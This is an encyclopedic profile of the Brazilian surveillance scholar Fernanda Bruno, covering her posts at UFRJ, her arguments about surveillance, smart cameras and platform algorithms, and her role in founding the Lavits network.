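# Fernanda Bruno: career and work of a Brazilian scholar of surveillance

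## Who is Fernanda Bruno, and what has her career been?

Fernanda Glória Bruno is a Brazilian communication scholar at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ). She studies surveillance and digital technology, particularly their role in how people experience, understand and shape themselves (subjectivity). She coordinates the MediaLab.UFRJ research laboratory and is a founding member of Lavits, a Latin American network for the study of surveillance.

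Bruno lists her subjects as technopolitics, surveillance, subjectivity and decolonial perspectives in *Fernanda Bruno*, her first-person entry in the directory of the A+ Alliance, a feminist network concerned with algorithms. Technopolitics covers how the design and use of technology exercise, spread or resist political power. She uses "decolonial perspective" to mean attention to how technology reproduces colonial structures in inequalities of gender, class and race. When asked about impact, she puts teaching before public debate. She describes this teaching as training people, above all in Latin America, to do research and act critically where technology meets society.

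Surveillance studies is the academic field that examines who watches, records and sorts people and populations, and with what effects. Much of it starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) analysed the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison. The cells stand in a ring around a central tower, from which a guard can see every prisoner. The prisoners cannot see into the tower, so they never know whether anyone is watching and have to behave as if someone always is. Later writers described practices that the Panopticon doesn't fit. The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen pointed to television, where the many watch the few. David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, wrote about "social sorting", in which organisations use personal data to put people into categories and then treat the categories differently.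 Bruno came to this literature asking how these forms of watching shape the selves of the people being watched.

Her main base for that work is ECO-UFRJ, the university's School of Communication, in the Urca district of Rio de Janeiro. ECO runs the graduate programme in Communication and Culture, Brazil's second-oldest graduate programme in communication. By its thirty-seventh year, the programme had awarded more than 300 doctorates and about 700 master's degrees, and its former students were running graduate programmes at several other Brazilian universities. It has two lines of research, one on media and sociocultural mediations and the other on communication technologies and aesthetics, which is close to Bruno's interests. UFRJ's *Technologies of Communication and Aesthetics* describes the second line as covering communication devices, art and media works, and the new subjectivities they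 produce.

Bruno is also a researcher of CNPq, Brazil's national research council. This title, which English versions of her biography translate as "Senior Researcher at" the council, normally refers to a research fellowship, not a second job. CNPq pays established academics a fixed-term monthly grant on top of their university salary, after a committee from their field has judged their proposed project and record. The fellowships come in levels, which Brazilian academics treat as a rough public measure of standing.

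### Psychology and communication at UFRJ

Bruno's biographies on research databases, journals and network sites don't list her degrees or give the year, title or supervisor of her doctorate. Her early publications give some idea of where she started. In 1996 she published a chapter on how people in modernity put themselves into words, including in private diaries and clinical confessions, and in 1997 a book, *Do sexual ao virtual* ("From the sexual to the virtual"). She was writing for the international field years before her posts abroad, when she and Paulo Vaz published a 2003 article on self-surveillance in the first volume of *Surveillance & Society*, the field's English-language journal.

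The first firm date for a university post is July 2004, when Bruno gave her position as adjunct professor at UFRJ's Institute of Psychology in the author's note to her article *Máquinas de ver, modos de ser* ("machines for seeing, ways of being"). She reused the title for a book in 2013. In Brazilian federal universities, *professor adjunto* is a regular career grade that ordinarily requires a doctorate, whereas American adjuncts are often part-time teachers on short contracts. Bruno had therefore very probably finished her doctorate by then. The note does not give the year of her appointment.

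The same note also lists her at ECO, as coordinator of a research group called CiberIDEA and a researcher in another programme, IDEA. She was therefore working in both psychology and communication in the earliest record of her as a professor, and the article is a fair example of how she combined them. It grew out of a project on "hybrid forms of cognition", funded by a foundation attached to UFRJ. The project sounds like psychology, but she published the article in *Revista FAMECOS*, a communication journal in Porto Alegre, and its material was weblogs, webcams, security cameras and databases. She examined the part other people's gaze plays in how individuals form an identity. That subject seems to need both disciplines, because it involves what the devices make visible and to whom, as well as what happens inside the person they expose.

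CiberIDEA is a research group that dates from 1998. According to UFRJ's *CIBERIDEA*, a page from about 2017, Bruno led the group at the time, with Henrique Antoun as her deputy, and its research crossed communication, philosophy and psychology. Its stated aims included consolidating partnerships between units of the university, such as the School of Communication and the Institute of Psychology, and training undergraduate and graduate students from both.

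In later public appearances she is usually identified as a communication scholar. In June 2009 she spoke at a colloquium on technological interfaces, the body and devices of control at the Fundação Casa de Rui Barbosa, a research institution in Rio. The programme listed her affiliation as ECO. Eduardo de Jesus later interviewed her for the journal *Dispositiva*. In *Vigilância hoje* (2013), he introduced her as a professor in the graduate programme in Communication and Culture and one of the main thinkers on surveillance at the time.

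Bruno appears to have belonged to both departments rather than moving from one to the other. *Fernanda Glória Bruno*, her entry in the Brazilian research information portal BrCris, dates from 2020 or later, and its Portuguese text still lists her as a professor in both the communication programme and the Institute of Psychology. The English text mentions only the communication programme, which may be why readers abroad rarely hear about her connection to psychology. It is not unusual in Brazil for a professor to hold a post in one unit of a university and supervise graduate students through another.

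There is no good evidence that Bruno also teaches in a graduate programme in psychology. The BrCris entry places her in the Institute, which is broader than any one programme within it, and names only the graduate programme in communication. CiberIDEA's work with graduate students from both units shows contact with psychology students, but does not establish that she is on a psychology programme's faculty.

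### Paris, London and the fellowship at Queen's

Bruno's first dated post abroad was as a visiting researcher at Sciences Po, the social science university in Paris, in 2010–2011. Her two hosts there were the médialab, which develops digital methods for social research, and the Center for International Studies. Her second post was at King's College London, where BrCris lists her as a visiting senior researcher in the Department of Digital Humanities in 2019–2020.

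Bruno has also been a research fellow of the Surveillance Studies Centre at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, which is Lyon's university. Of her three foreign affiliations, this is the one most clearly in surveillance studies, and she had been citing Lyon's books since at least 2004. BrCris calls her a *pesquisadora colaboradora*, or collaborating researcher, which suggests a looser tie than a residence in Canada and would explain how she could hold the fellowship while visiting London.

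The dates of the Queen's fellowship are harder to establish, because an old biography of Bruno has spread around the web and nobody seems to have updated the copies. *Fernanda Bruno*, the author page at Internet Policy Review, a journal on internet regulation, lists both the London and Queen's posts as current, so its text must date from 2019 or 2020. Nearly the same wording appears in *fernanda bruno*, a page of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, an organisation that promotes online platforms owned by their workers and users. Either page could mislead readers into thinking she is still in London.

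The BrCris version is a revision of that text. The reviser put the London visit in the past and added the years, but left the Queen's fellowship under "currently". The fellowship outlasted the London visit if the reviser checked both posts, but it may not have if the reviser updated only the London one. A shorter biography, *Fernanda Bruno*, on the site of DAWN, a network of feminist scholars and activists from the global South, mentions neither post, but it is undated and could be older or trimmed. It is safe to say only that she held the Queen's fellowship in 2019–2020 and perhaps for some time afterwards.

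The biographies also give neither a starting year nor a level for her CNPq fellowship, though the Internet Policy Review text shows that she held it by 2019 or 2020. The English versions use the word "senior", which looks more like a translator's courtesy than a rank. CNPq does have a senior category, for researchers with many years at its top levels, but the Portuguese text in BrCris calls her simply *pesquisadora do CNPq*.

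The BrCris entry is also the latest of these accounts that can be dated, so it is the best guide to her present position. It lists her as an associate professor in the graduate programme in Communication and Culture, a professor at the Institute of Psychology, coordinator of MediaLab.UFRJ and a CNPq researcher. In the federal system, associate professor is the grade above adjunct and one below full professor (*titular*), so she has been promoted at least once since 2004. The entry counts a 2013 book among her recent ones, so she may have been promoted again since it was written.

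## What do her books and articles argue?

Most of Bruno's writing argues that the technologies people use to watch each other also shape the kind of people they become. In 2004 she was writing about weblogs and webcams, by 2012 about "smart" security cameras, and since 2018 she has written mostly about the algorithms of large online platforms.

### From the prison tower to the weblog

Bruno set out the idea in her 2004 article *Máquinas de ver, modos de ser*. The title sums up her reading of Foucault, for whom prisons, schools, barracks and factories were machines of seeing that produced ways of being. Under a monarchy, the king and his court were on display. Disciplinary institutions instead made ordinary people visible, especially those who deviated from the norm.

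Bruno uses the idea of the norm to explain why prisoners in the Panopticon would change, since the hidden guard explains only why they behave. A school that punishes a pupil for bad work also labels him a stupid pupil, and he comes to fear being one and checks himself for signs of it. Examinations then make him a "case", with a file and a biography that he takes for the truth about himself. Eventually he watches his own thoughts and desires, driven by guilt.

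Weblogs and webcams do not fit this picture. The disciplined person got the attention of others whether he wanted it or not, and might escape it in his private life, but a blogger has to win an audience. Bruno calls this a privatisation of the other's gaze, and connects it with the wider trend of making individuals responsible for their own health, training and work. She rejects the complaint that bloggers are superficial because it assumes that the real self is hidden inside and that whatever people show is a mask. On her account, bloggers make the self by showing it. She offers this as a provisional hypothesis, and that caution suits her evidence, which consisted of a few studies of online diaries and the remark "My blog is my life, and everyone has a life," made by Roberta Carvalho, a blogger whose blog someone had plagiarised.

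Bruno argues that surveillance through databases doesn't require watching particular people. An analyst combines impersonal categories, such as districts, age groups or buying habits, into the profile of a likely criminal or customer, and only then looks for individuals who fit it. Prison was meant to reform a known individual, whereas a profiler wants to stop a crime or make a sale and has little interest in why people act as they do.

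The Panopticon works only on people who know that someone may be watching, so Bruno asks what a faceless observer, often unknown to the people under observation, could do to their sense of self. She argues that people come to see themselves as potential patients or potential victims of crime, accept surveillance as a help, and manage their own behaviour to reduce the risk. They feel responsible, whereas the disciplined person felt guilty, a contrast she and Paulo Vaz had already drawn in their 2003 article on self-surveillance. That article is her most cited work in Rankless's count, with 101 citations against 19 for the next.

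The answer suits a patient whose doctor has told her about a genetic risk. It works less well for a shopper whose credit-card purchases feed databases he has never heard of, which is Bruno's own example of how surveillance now operates. She says in the article that she doesn't claim to settle the question. She also doesn't think discipline has gone away, and mentions Brazilian companies that were reading their workers' email and firing people over it.

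### Distributed surveillance

Bruno calls the newer arrangement distributed surveillance, which has no single centre or watcher and is spread across many devices, purposes and participants. She developed the concept in a chapter of *Vigilância e visibilidade* ("surveillance and visibility", 2010), using the example of criminalsearches.com, a website where anyone could look up crimes and criminals. According to Pintor's summary of the chapter in *Imaginário e violência* (2010), distributed surveillance has no hierarchy, extends into communication, leisure and social life as well as security, and erodes the old division between suspects and the people who watch them.

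A post on Bruno's blog, *Dispositivo de Visibilidade*, is a small example of why she finds the Panopticon a poor model. The music site Last.fm used a plug-in to record everything its users listened to, and made the record available. On 14 September 2009, Bruno commented on an article that called this a "panopticism of taste". She liked the subject but thought the analogy worked only superficially and weakened the article. She wrote that a better comparison was Taste Fabric, a project by Pattie Maes, whom she credits as one of the people behind Amazon's recommendation agent.

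The post is one paragraph long, but the reasons behind it can be found in her 2004 account of the Panopticon. Bentham's prisoners can't see their neighbours or choose their cells, while Last.fm users could browse each other's listening and installed the plug-in themselves. The most important difference is that the guard represents a norm the prisoner is meant to internalize, whereas a recommendation system doesn't set a norm for what people should listen to. It records and classifies their habits in order to suggest the next song. The two share only constant, anonymous observation, and a reader who looks for a guard in Last.fm will overlook how it classifies listening habits.

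Two weeks later, on the same blog, she recommended a book by the sociologist Michalis Lianos, who argues that modern services control people by arranging the settings in which they act, and even require them to be autonomous. She agreed with most of it but did not share his regret for the face-to-face relations that such services replace, because she saw no reason to think that face-to-face control was any gentler.

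*Vigilância e visibilidade*, which Bruno edited with Rodrigo Firmino and Marta Kanashiro, contains a counterexample to the concept of distributed surveillance. Nelson Arteaga Botello's chapter describes Huixquilucan, a Mexican municipality that put cameras along its borders in 2004, arguing that crime came from its neighbours. The line between the people being protected and the people under suspicion remained as sharp as ever. The book has three parts, on watched spaces, surveillance and visibility in communication technologies, and identification in Brazil. Its cases include a programme that let anyone with an internet connection help police the Texas border by webcam, the photographic files of Brazil's political police, and the country's single identity document. Pintor thinks the whole book is about an imagination steeped in violence, though she concedes that the editors' introduction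 doesn't make that link.

Bruno also co-wrote a chapter with Consuelo Lins on the aesthetics of surveillance. She later told de Jesus that her interest in the subject came from how phone footage and private security video had given the media a taste for catching people in the act, which mixed journalism, policing and titillation. This made surveillance feel like a natural way of looking, and she valued artists such as the Surveillance Camera Players for making it feel strange again. She also edited *Limiares da imagem* ("thresholds of the image"), a collection on technology and aesthetics in contemporary culture, with Antonio Fatorelli, whose field is photography and new media, according to Eco.Pós UFRJ's *Faculty*.

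### "Smart" cameras

*Contramanual para câmeras inteligentes* (Bruno, 2012) offers a "counter-manual" for smart cameras, which analyse their own pictures. Bruno examines what manufacturers and engineers promise and identifies the kind of control that those promises assume. She groups the material under three headings.

**Attention to irregularities.** The software is marketed as a remedy for guards' fatigue. Industry research held that most people's attention falls below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching screens, and some studies found as many as 78 screens to one guard. The software therefore picks out what guards should look at. One system, DETER, monitored car parks and similar areas for speeding vehicles, running pedestrians, people walking in a zigzag, and several vehicles entering at once by different routes. Bruno argues that such a system makes only the irregular worth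 seeing and treats it as a sign of threat. Disciplinary surveillance, by contrast, covered every detail of the ordinary life that these cameras treat as background.

Bruno argues that these systems classify people by their outward conduct. She accepts the description given by J. W. Davis, who designed one of them: "We care what you do, not who you are." She contrasts the software with the work of Alphonse Bertillon, the nineteenth-century French police official who catalogued criminals' ears and forearms. In her view, those older catalogues treated the body as a sign of an underlying criminal personality. The software reduces bodies to moving silhouettes and compares them with patterns of normal movement. Its makers can present it as less invasive because it doesn't need to stop anyone or know their name.

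**Anticipation.** The cameras are supposed to allow a response before anything happens. Bruno's example is a person who stands too long at the edge of a metro platform. If staff step in, nobody will know whether that person was going to jump, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. Her extreme case is FAST, a US Department of Homeland Security project that measured skin temperature, heartbeat and breathing from about two metres away to look for signs of hostile intent. She is right about any single alarm, but an operator could test a whole system by logging its alerts for a while without acting on them.

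Bruno notes that all this describes how the cameras would ideally work. Most were prototypes in 2012, and she expected them to work badly. She thought this would make little difference, because each failure becomes a reason to fund the next generation. As support, she says that research keeps finding no evidence that video surveillance reduces urban crime, but she cites none of that research.

### The 2013 book and Rüdiger's objection

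*Máquinas de ver, modos de ser* (2013) brings these strands together. It argues that surveillance in democratic societies no longer resembles the Panopticon or Orwell's Big Brother. Bruno describes it as "a reticular, sprawling and diversified process full of ambiguities" (quoted in Rüdiger, *From body surveillance to the eclipse of subjectivity*, 2014). The same cameras and networks serve control, pleasure, sociability and care, and people also use them against the authorities, for example by filming officials who break the law. Bruno therefore doesn't see resistance as coming from innocent people outside the system.

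Judging by the pages Rüdiger cites, the book starts with this definition and the pleasures of seeing and being seen, reaches participation and counter-surveillance around page 134, and then turns to data mining and profiling. Separate, often illustrated boxes contain the documentation, with links to the blog where she had been collecting material since 2007.

Rüdiger, who teaches in Porto Alegre, admires the book but thinks Bruno doesn't follow her argument to its conclusion. She shows that profiling software assembles fragments of data from many people to influence types of conduct. No one watches anyone or needs to know an identifiable individual. In that case, he argues, "surveillance" is the wrong concept and "subjectivity" is in decline. He prefers Martin Heidegger's notion of enframing, in which technology orders everything, including people, as a stock of resources. He also criticizes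 her for playing down the market.

Rüdiger and Bruno disagree about whether the old terms still apply, but hardly at all about the facts, since Rüdiger's best evidence comes from Bruno's own writing. Bruno writes that the newer surveillance works "less with the look than with informational systems", and that a statistical profile is a pattern of occurrence and not a measure of anyone. She had said much the same in 2004.

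He has a good case about the term "surveillance". In her interview with de Jesus, held before the review, Bruno says that smart cameras act below or above the level of the individual, and that some practices fit neither "discipline" nor "control" and force scholars to think beyond both. Her later work uses the vocabulary of watching much less.

"Subjectivity" is harder to give up. It is in eclipse only if it means a private inner life, and Bruno had been arguing for nine years that selves also form on the outside, in what people do and show. She adds two examples in the interview, but neither quite meets the objection. In the first, she imagines a guard turning her away because her conduct contains signs of a threat, and asks how she could contest something she hasn't yet done. This shows that profiling can harm a person, but not that it forms a self. The second is Brazil's street protests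 of June 2013, where she saw individual complaints on social networks turn into a collective "we". But the protesters did that by talking to each other, and Rüdiger's claim is about the software. Her best reply is still the one from 2004, that people take on the risks a profile assigns to them, but it applies only to people who know about the profile.

### Algorithms and platforms since 2018

*Tecnopolíticas da vigilância* ("technopolitics of surveillance", 2018) marks the turn to algorithms. Bruno edited it with Bruno Cardoso, Marta Kanashiro, Luciana Guilhon and Lucas Melgaço, and many of the authors came from Lavits. Saliba (2021), in *A vigilância como objeto de pesquisa*, lists its four parts:

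- **Governability and neoliberalism** opens with Shoshana Zuboff on Google's parent company and "surveillance capitalism", and includes a chapter on the security technology Brazil bought for the 2014 World Cup and 2016 Olympics.
- **Culture of surveillance** has David Lyon on how people take part in watching themselves and others, and Paula Sibilia on Google searches and the right to be forgotten.
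- **(In)visibilities** covers drones, genetic traces and an interview, which Bruno conducted with Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay, about architecture as forensic evidence.
- **Technoresistances** collects work on activists, open radio spectrum and the collective mapping of security cameras.

Saliba praises the book for avoiding the questions typical of the global North. The praise fits the case studies better than the theory, much of which comes from Zuboff, Lyon and the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns.

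Bruno's own chapter is about Rio de Janeiro. The city's Operations Centre gathers huge amounts of urban data and uses algorithms to pick out irregularities in traffic or flooding, sometimes before they happen. She contrasts this with Vila Autódromo, a community that the Olympic works threatened with removal, where a project mapped the area by drone and gave the aerial photographs to the residents.

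In the same year she began writing about what she calls the psychic economy of algorithms, first in an essay for the newspaper *Nexo Jornal* and then in a longer article. *Economia psíquica dos algoritmos e laboratório de plataforma* (Bruno, Bentes and Faltay, 2019) defines it as the investment of science, business and society in capturing and using psychological and emotional information from what people do online. Companies make money from this data, researchers use the same data to produce knowledge about people, and both use it to steer behaviour. The market, which Rüdiger had found missing from the book, is central to this later work.

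Their main case is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on about 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality test taken by only 270,000 people. Bruno and her co-authors argue that the firm wanted correlations, for instance between extroversion and number of friends, so that it could guess the traits of strangers with similar habits. They say it had little use for deep knowledge of the people who took the test. Following the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, they call this knowledge of "dividuals", or parts of people. This goes further towards answering Rüdiger than anything in the 2013 interview, because it explains how a system can target a message at one person without deep knowledge of any individual.

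Bruno and her co-authors also describe a shift from prediction to capture in how platforms use data, an idea they take largely from the anthropologist Nick Seaver. Early recommendation systems were built to predict how many stars a user would give a film, and engineers judged them by their accuracy. Newer ones are designed to keep the user on the platform. They rely less on stated opinions than on pauses, skipped songs and time spent on a post, and their designers borrow from behavioural psychology to turn use into habit.

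Bruno and her co-authors call the result a "platform laboratory" because the companies constantly test their designs on users. The best-known test is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014, which altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 people for a week without telling them. When Facebook cut the positive posts they saw, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1%. Bruno and her co-authors consider this close to meaningless scientifically. They give more weight to a side effect, that people who saw emotional posts of either kind became more active, and infer that a platform can influence behaviour without knowing anyone's personality. That is a large inference from a finding the experimenters mentioned only in passing. Their broader claim, that a company operating at this scale can tolerate many errors and learn from them, is easier to accept.

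Bruno (2022), in *Racionalidade algorítmica & subjetividade maquínica*, places all this within data extractivism, the large-scale taking of data and value from people and territories, which she links to colonial practices. She insists that companies have to manufacture data, for example by adding buttons that turn a feeling into something a machine can count, although the comparison with mining could suggest that the data already exists. She also writes of a "hijacking of the future", in which a platform keeps anticipating a person's next step and so narrows what that person might do.

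The chapter's best observation is that platform companies hold contradictory views of their users. Their designers assume that users are irrational and need a push, so Netflix loads the next episode and Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Yet the same companies describe that driver as a free entrepreneur who is responsible for his own choices. Bruno doesn't defend the free individual in response, because she thinks complaints about manipulation often wrongly assume that people could choose without any influence. For her, the question is which networks of influence people want to build. She took the same position against Lianos in 2009, but here she adds a political programme of regulating the platforms, confronting the monopolies and imagining technology beyond the big companies.

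She took the argument to AI law in December 2024. In *IA emocional e design capcioso*, Bruno, Faltay and colleagues (2024) examine deceptive design, meaning interfaces that exploit users' psychological weak spots, and AI that infers emotions. They ask what sovereignty could mean for a person, rather than a state, if Freud was right that the ego is not master in its own house. They warn that regulators tend to imagine citizens as either fully autonomous or helplessly vulnerable. They argue that neither individual effort nor law can secure this sovereignty for good, so people have to keep working on it collectively.

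Bruno and her co-authors examine a problem in the European Union's AI Act, which defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data and ties such data to identifying a particular person. The digital rights group Access Now objected that sweat on the palms, one of the signals in a lie detector, can be used to guess someone's emotions without identifying them, so a company might claim that its device falls outside the rules. Bruno and her co-authors accept the objection and add that privacy isn't the only thing at stake. They would also ask how such systems produce supposed truths about people and how these affect those people's lives.

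## What did she help to build at MediaLab.UFRJ and Lavits?

Bruno founded Lavits with Rodrigo Firmino and Marta Kanashiro, who also edited *Vigilância e visibilidade* with her. Firmino works on cities at the Pontifical Catholic University of Paraná (PUCPR) in Curitiba. Kanashiro is a social scientist who was then at Unicamp, the state university in Campinas. For her master's thesis, she had studied the security cameras in a São Paulo park and found that they had led prostitutes there to change how they dressed and approached clients. Kanashiro told Unicamp's newspaper that the founders wanted to bring together studies that had been isolated from each other (Cruz, 2010).

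### From Curitiba to Salvador

They began with a symposium, "Surveillance, Security and Social Control in Latin America", held in Curitiba on 4–6 March 2009. In *Apresentação*, their introduction to the proceedings, Firmino, Bruno and Kanashiro (2009) wrote that there was no record of an earlier event on the subject in the region. They thought the region needed one because of its history. Many Latin American countries had been through long dictatorships, which still affected how the security services behaved and how far people trusted the state. The United States had also monitored the region through the war on drugs and the control of migration. Yet they wrote that the "surveillance society" was "essentially a Euro-American concept" that scholars had hardly tested elsewhere.

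That last remark is in the Spanish and English versions of the introduction but not in the Portuguese one. The founders weren't breaking with the northern field, since its international association, the Surveillance Studies Network, and the journal *Surveillance & Society* helped to conceive the symposium. Two of the four keynote speakers, David Lyon and David Murakami Wood, worked in Canada and Britain. The others were Luis Antonio Machado da Silva, from Rio, and Nelson Arteaga Botello, from the Autonomous University of the State of Mexico.

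Bruno was one of the three organisers, and her graduate programme at ECO was one of the two sponsors. Firmino's university hosted the event, and he seems to have edited the proceedings, which ran to more than 600 pages, on his own. In *Proceedings and videos for the SSSCLA'09* (2009), a post on his blog, he apologised for the delay and explained that one person had done all the editing.

The network followed within months. In September 2009 Bruno referred to it on her blog as the *Rede de Estudos sobre Vigilância e Visibilidade na América Latina*, or network of studies on surveillance and visibility in Latin America. Visibility was the central idea of her early work. Some time between Cruz's article of August 2010 and September 2014, the network replaced "visibility" in its name with "technology and society".

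Arteaga Botello's university hosted the second symposium, on identification and identity, in Toluca on 16–18 March 2010. Bruno posted the call for papers on her blog. The call's premise was that Latin American states had installed large identification systems after decades of colonial, military and single-party rule, and that migration, fear of terrorism and new public policies had since given them more reasons to do so. Registration was free, but participants had to fund their own travel and hotels. Five of the seven organising committee members worked in Brazil: Bruno, Firmino, Kanashiro, Danilo Doneda from a law school in Rio, and André Lemos from the Federal University of Bahia. The other two, Arteaga Botello and Roberto Fuentes Rionda, worked in Mexico.

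The imbalance has lasted. In *Building a Latin American Agenda for Studies on Surveillance, Technology, and Society*, an article for *Surveillance & Society*, Firmino and Bruno (2022) acknowledge that Brazilians have done most of the organising, with important contributions from Argentina, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. They describe integration between countries on a small budget as one of the network's biggest challenges. Three of the six symposia they list were held in Brazil, and all five laboratories they name are there.

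In 2010 the founders were planning a third symposium for Córdoba, Argentina, in March 2011. Either it didn't take place or the network doesn't count it, because the third on the official list is the Rio de Janeiro symposium of 13–15 May 2015. In its call for papers, Lavits (2014) invited activists and artists as well as academics, and suggested 21 topics. Several were in the news, such as the mass surveillance Edward Snowden had exposed, the monitoring of street protests, and mega-events, which Rio was hosting at the time. Others included surveillance under the military dictatorships and some of Bruno's own subjects, such as self-monitoring, the body and the aesthetics of surveillance.

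After Rio the symposia became more frequent. Buenos Aires hosted one in 2016 on new paradigms of surveillance, and Santiago hosted another in 2017 on democracy and privacy. Lavits ran the Santiago meeting with the University of Chile and the Fundación Datos Protegidos, a Chilean data protection group. TEDIC, a digital rights organisation from Paraguay, said it would take part.

The sixth symposium, in Salvador on 26–28 June 2019, was about surveillance, gender and race. The Surveillance Studies Network paid for part of it, the first time it had funded a regional event. Gus (2019) posted a reminder about the call for proposals, *LAVITS 2019*, one week before the deadline on a mailing list of the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing.

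Salvador is the last symposium on Firmino and Bruno's 2022 list. Researchers were still using the network as an affiliation in October 2024, when the interview *O Tecnoceno e o restabelecimento de um horizonte de urgência* (Parra, Teixeira and Vallejo, 2024) introduced the sociologist Henrique Parra as a Lavits researcher.

### MediaLab.UFRJ and the Ford grants

The network's best-documented funding came from the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, and all of it went to UFRJ. In January 2015 the foundation granted the university $200,000 for MediaLab.UFRJ to "articulate" the network (in Brazilian usage, to connect and coordinate people) and to encourage debate between civil society, government and academics. That grant ran until September 2018. In February 2019 the foundation approved another $200,000 to strengthen the network and to study how states in the region watch vulnerable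 groups. The third grant, made in March 2021, was for applied research on data extractivism, technopolitics and a decolonial agenda after the pandemic. It started at $200,000, and the foundation doubled it in July 2023.

The three grants come to $800,000 over almost eleven years, or about $73,000 a year for a network that covers most of a continent. They probably still helped, since Lavits held two symposia in the six years before the first grant and four in the five years after it. But the money can't explain the whole revival, because the organisers had announced the Rio symposium the previous September.

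MediaLab.UFRJ probably dates from between 2010 and 2014. Cruz identified CiberIDEA as Bruno's research group in August 2010, and by September 2014 MediaLab.UFRJ had its own web domain, which hosted the Rio symposium's site. Firmino and Bruno include it among the laboratories established during the network's first thirteen years, but they also include Labjor, Unicamp's journalism laboratory, where Kanashiro was already working in 2009, so the list can't be used to date the lab. MediaLab.UFRJ did not simply replace CiberIDEA, which Bruno was still leading in about 2017.

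Bruno's own work at the lab is harder to identify. The foundation's grant records don't name her or anyone else on the staff, and only the first mentions the lab. If she was already its coordinator in 2015, as seems likely, she led the group that Ford paid to maintain the Lavits network. That would be a substantial contribution, though the research that network members did elsewhere was not hers.

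The third grant ended in November 2025, so its subjects are the best guide to the lab's work that year. It is unclear who has funded the work since, or what the lab has taken up in 2026.

### The decolonial agenda

Firmino and Bruno's article is the fullest statement of what Lavits calls its decolonial agenda. They write about surveillance societies in the plural because the collection and analysis of data on people takes a different form in each region, depending on its history. This develops a criticism they made with Kanashiro in 2009, that scholars had based the idea of a surveillance society on Europe and North America and hardly tested it elsewhere. They also ask what watching and being watched mean in places with deep inequalities of race, gender and class.

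They argue that colonialism is "recursive", meaning that it keeps returning in new technologies. They call Latin America a testbed, where companies and governments extract resources, and try out and spread technologies, without proper legal, economic, social or environmental protection. The burden falls mainly on black and Indigenous communities and on women.

The article makes a better case for the missing protections than for the testing. Firmino and Bruno don't name a technology that a company tried out in Latin America before selling it in richer countries, and one of their examples suggests the opposite order. They write that the "smart city", in which technology firms supply the systems for running a city, is in crisis in the global North but still popular in Latin America. Kanashiro described something similar in 2010, when she told Cruz that the makers of cameras and biometric systems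 were interested in Latin America, China and Russia because they had already saturated Europe, North America and Japan. That seems to describe a late market rather than a testing ground, though people in a late market may be just as poorly protected.

In Firmino and Bruno's usage, states as well as large corporations practise data extractivism. The data may concern people's behaviour, emotions, health or work, or the environment. Bruno's own chapter of the same year concentrates on platforms and their users. The article with Firmino gives more attention to the state and land, and connects the apparently limitless extraction of data with the limited natural resources it depends on.

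Firmino and Bruno's example of delivery couriers shows how far they stretch the idea of extractivism. During the pandemic more people took up delivery work in Brazil, and competition pushed down their pay. The platforms collected data on the couriers and, through them, on the customers. Meanwhile the couriers risked infection so that people who could afford delivery were able to stay at home. Firmino and Bruno count this transfer of risk as extractivism too. The transfer was unjust, but it would have been unjust even if the platforms had collected no data. Using one term for both the data collection and the transfer of risk makes it harder to tell which harms a data protection law could fix and which need a labour law.

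The agenda also has a constructive side. They take the idea of "technodiversity" from the philosopher Yuk Hui, the view that technology is not one universal thing and that different peoples can develop it in different directions. They find it among Indigenous peoples, feminist collectives and activists in poor districts. They object to describing favelas, Brazil's poor and largely self-built neighbourhoods, only by what they lack, such as infrastructure or order. They also criticise the authorities for valuing the informal arrangements of the rich while criminalising those of the poor. Citing Parra's work on collective rights and the rights of nature, they question whether the liberal idea of an individual with rights is enough. Bruno expresses similar doubts elsewhere about the free individual as a defence against platforms.

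Arteaga Botello had proposed such a programme ten years before Firmino and Bruno. His *Surveillance Studies* (2012), published in the same journal, set out "an agenda for Latin America" and examined what had held the field back there. Firmino and Bruno don't cite him, which is odd given that he spoke at the Curitiba meeting and hosted the one in Toluca.

Outside observers agree that a regional field now exists. In 2016, the review essay *Localizing Surveillance* described surveillance studies as an autonomous branch of Latin American social research. Duarte, Nunes and Lima (2023), in *Estudos de vigilância*, an introduction to the field for Brazilian readers, date the change to roughly the previous decade. Before that, researchers mostly wrote about prisons, crime and policing, and a lack of funding made it hard to join international networks. Duarte and colleagues also say that the region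 now has its own research agenda, but they cite Firmino and Bruno's article for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

They report a criticism that matters more for Lavits, which is that recent work in surveillance studies relies too much on case studies. These stress what is peculiar to one place or technology and don't engage enough with the field's shared theories. The criticism applies to the whole field, but a programme that insists on local circumstances is particularly open to it.

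### The projects

Firmino and Bruno describe several projects to show the agenda in practice. Most of them were the work of other people in the network.

One study, part of an initiative called Education Under Surveillance, examined how much public universities in South America depend on large technology companies. It covered 335 public institutions and found that about 80% had agreements with such companies. Firmino and Bruno conclude that Google and Microsoft increasingly dominate the universities' communications. The figure shows that such agreements were already common, but a single count can't show an increase. Firmino and Bruno cite a paper that Leonardo Ribeiro da Cruz, Filipe Saraiva and Tel Amiel gave at the Salvador symposium. Its title refers only to Brazil, so the South American total may come from a later stage of the research. Bruno did not co-write the paper.

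Another project, Digital Peripheries and Subaltern Urbanism, studied how people in poor districts use data and digital tools to reclaim the places where they live. It began with digital activists in Rio's biggest favelas and expanded to similar movements elsewhere in Latin America. Some of the activists later did their own master's and doctoral research at Jararaca, a laboratory at Firmino's university, with funding from Lavits.

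Lavits has campaigned to ban facial recognition in Brazil, where public services increasingly use it. Its members worked with activists, social movements and politicians at the municipal, state and federal levels. Firmino and Bruno begin the case for a ban with racial figures from a 2022 report by IDDD, a Brazilian legal defence institute, and data_labe, a data organisation based in a Rio favela. Black people, who in Brazilian statistics usually include those who describe themselves as brown, make up 54% of the population, 85% of the people police stop in Brazilian cities, and two thirds of prisoners. If these figures are right, police stop black Brazilians at nearly five times the rate of everyone else.

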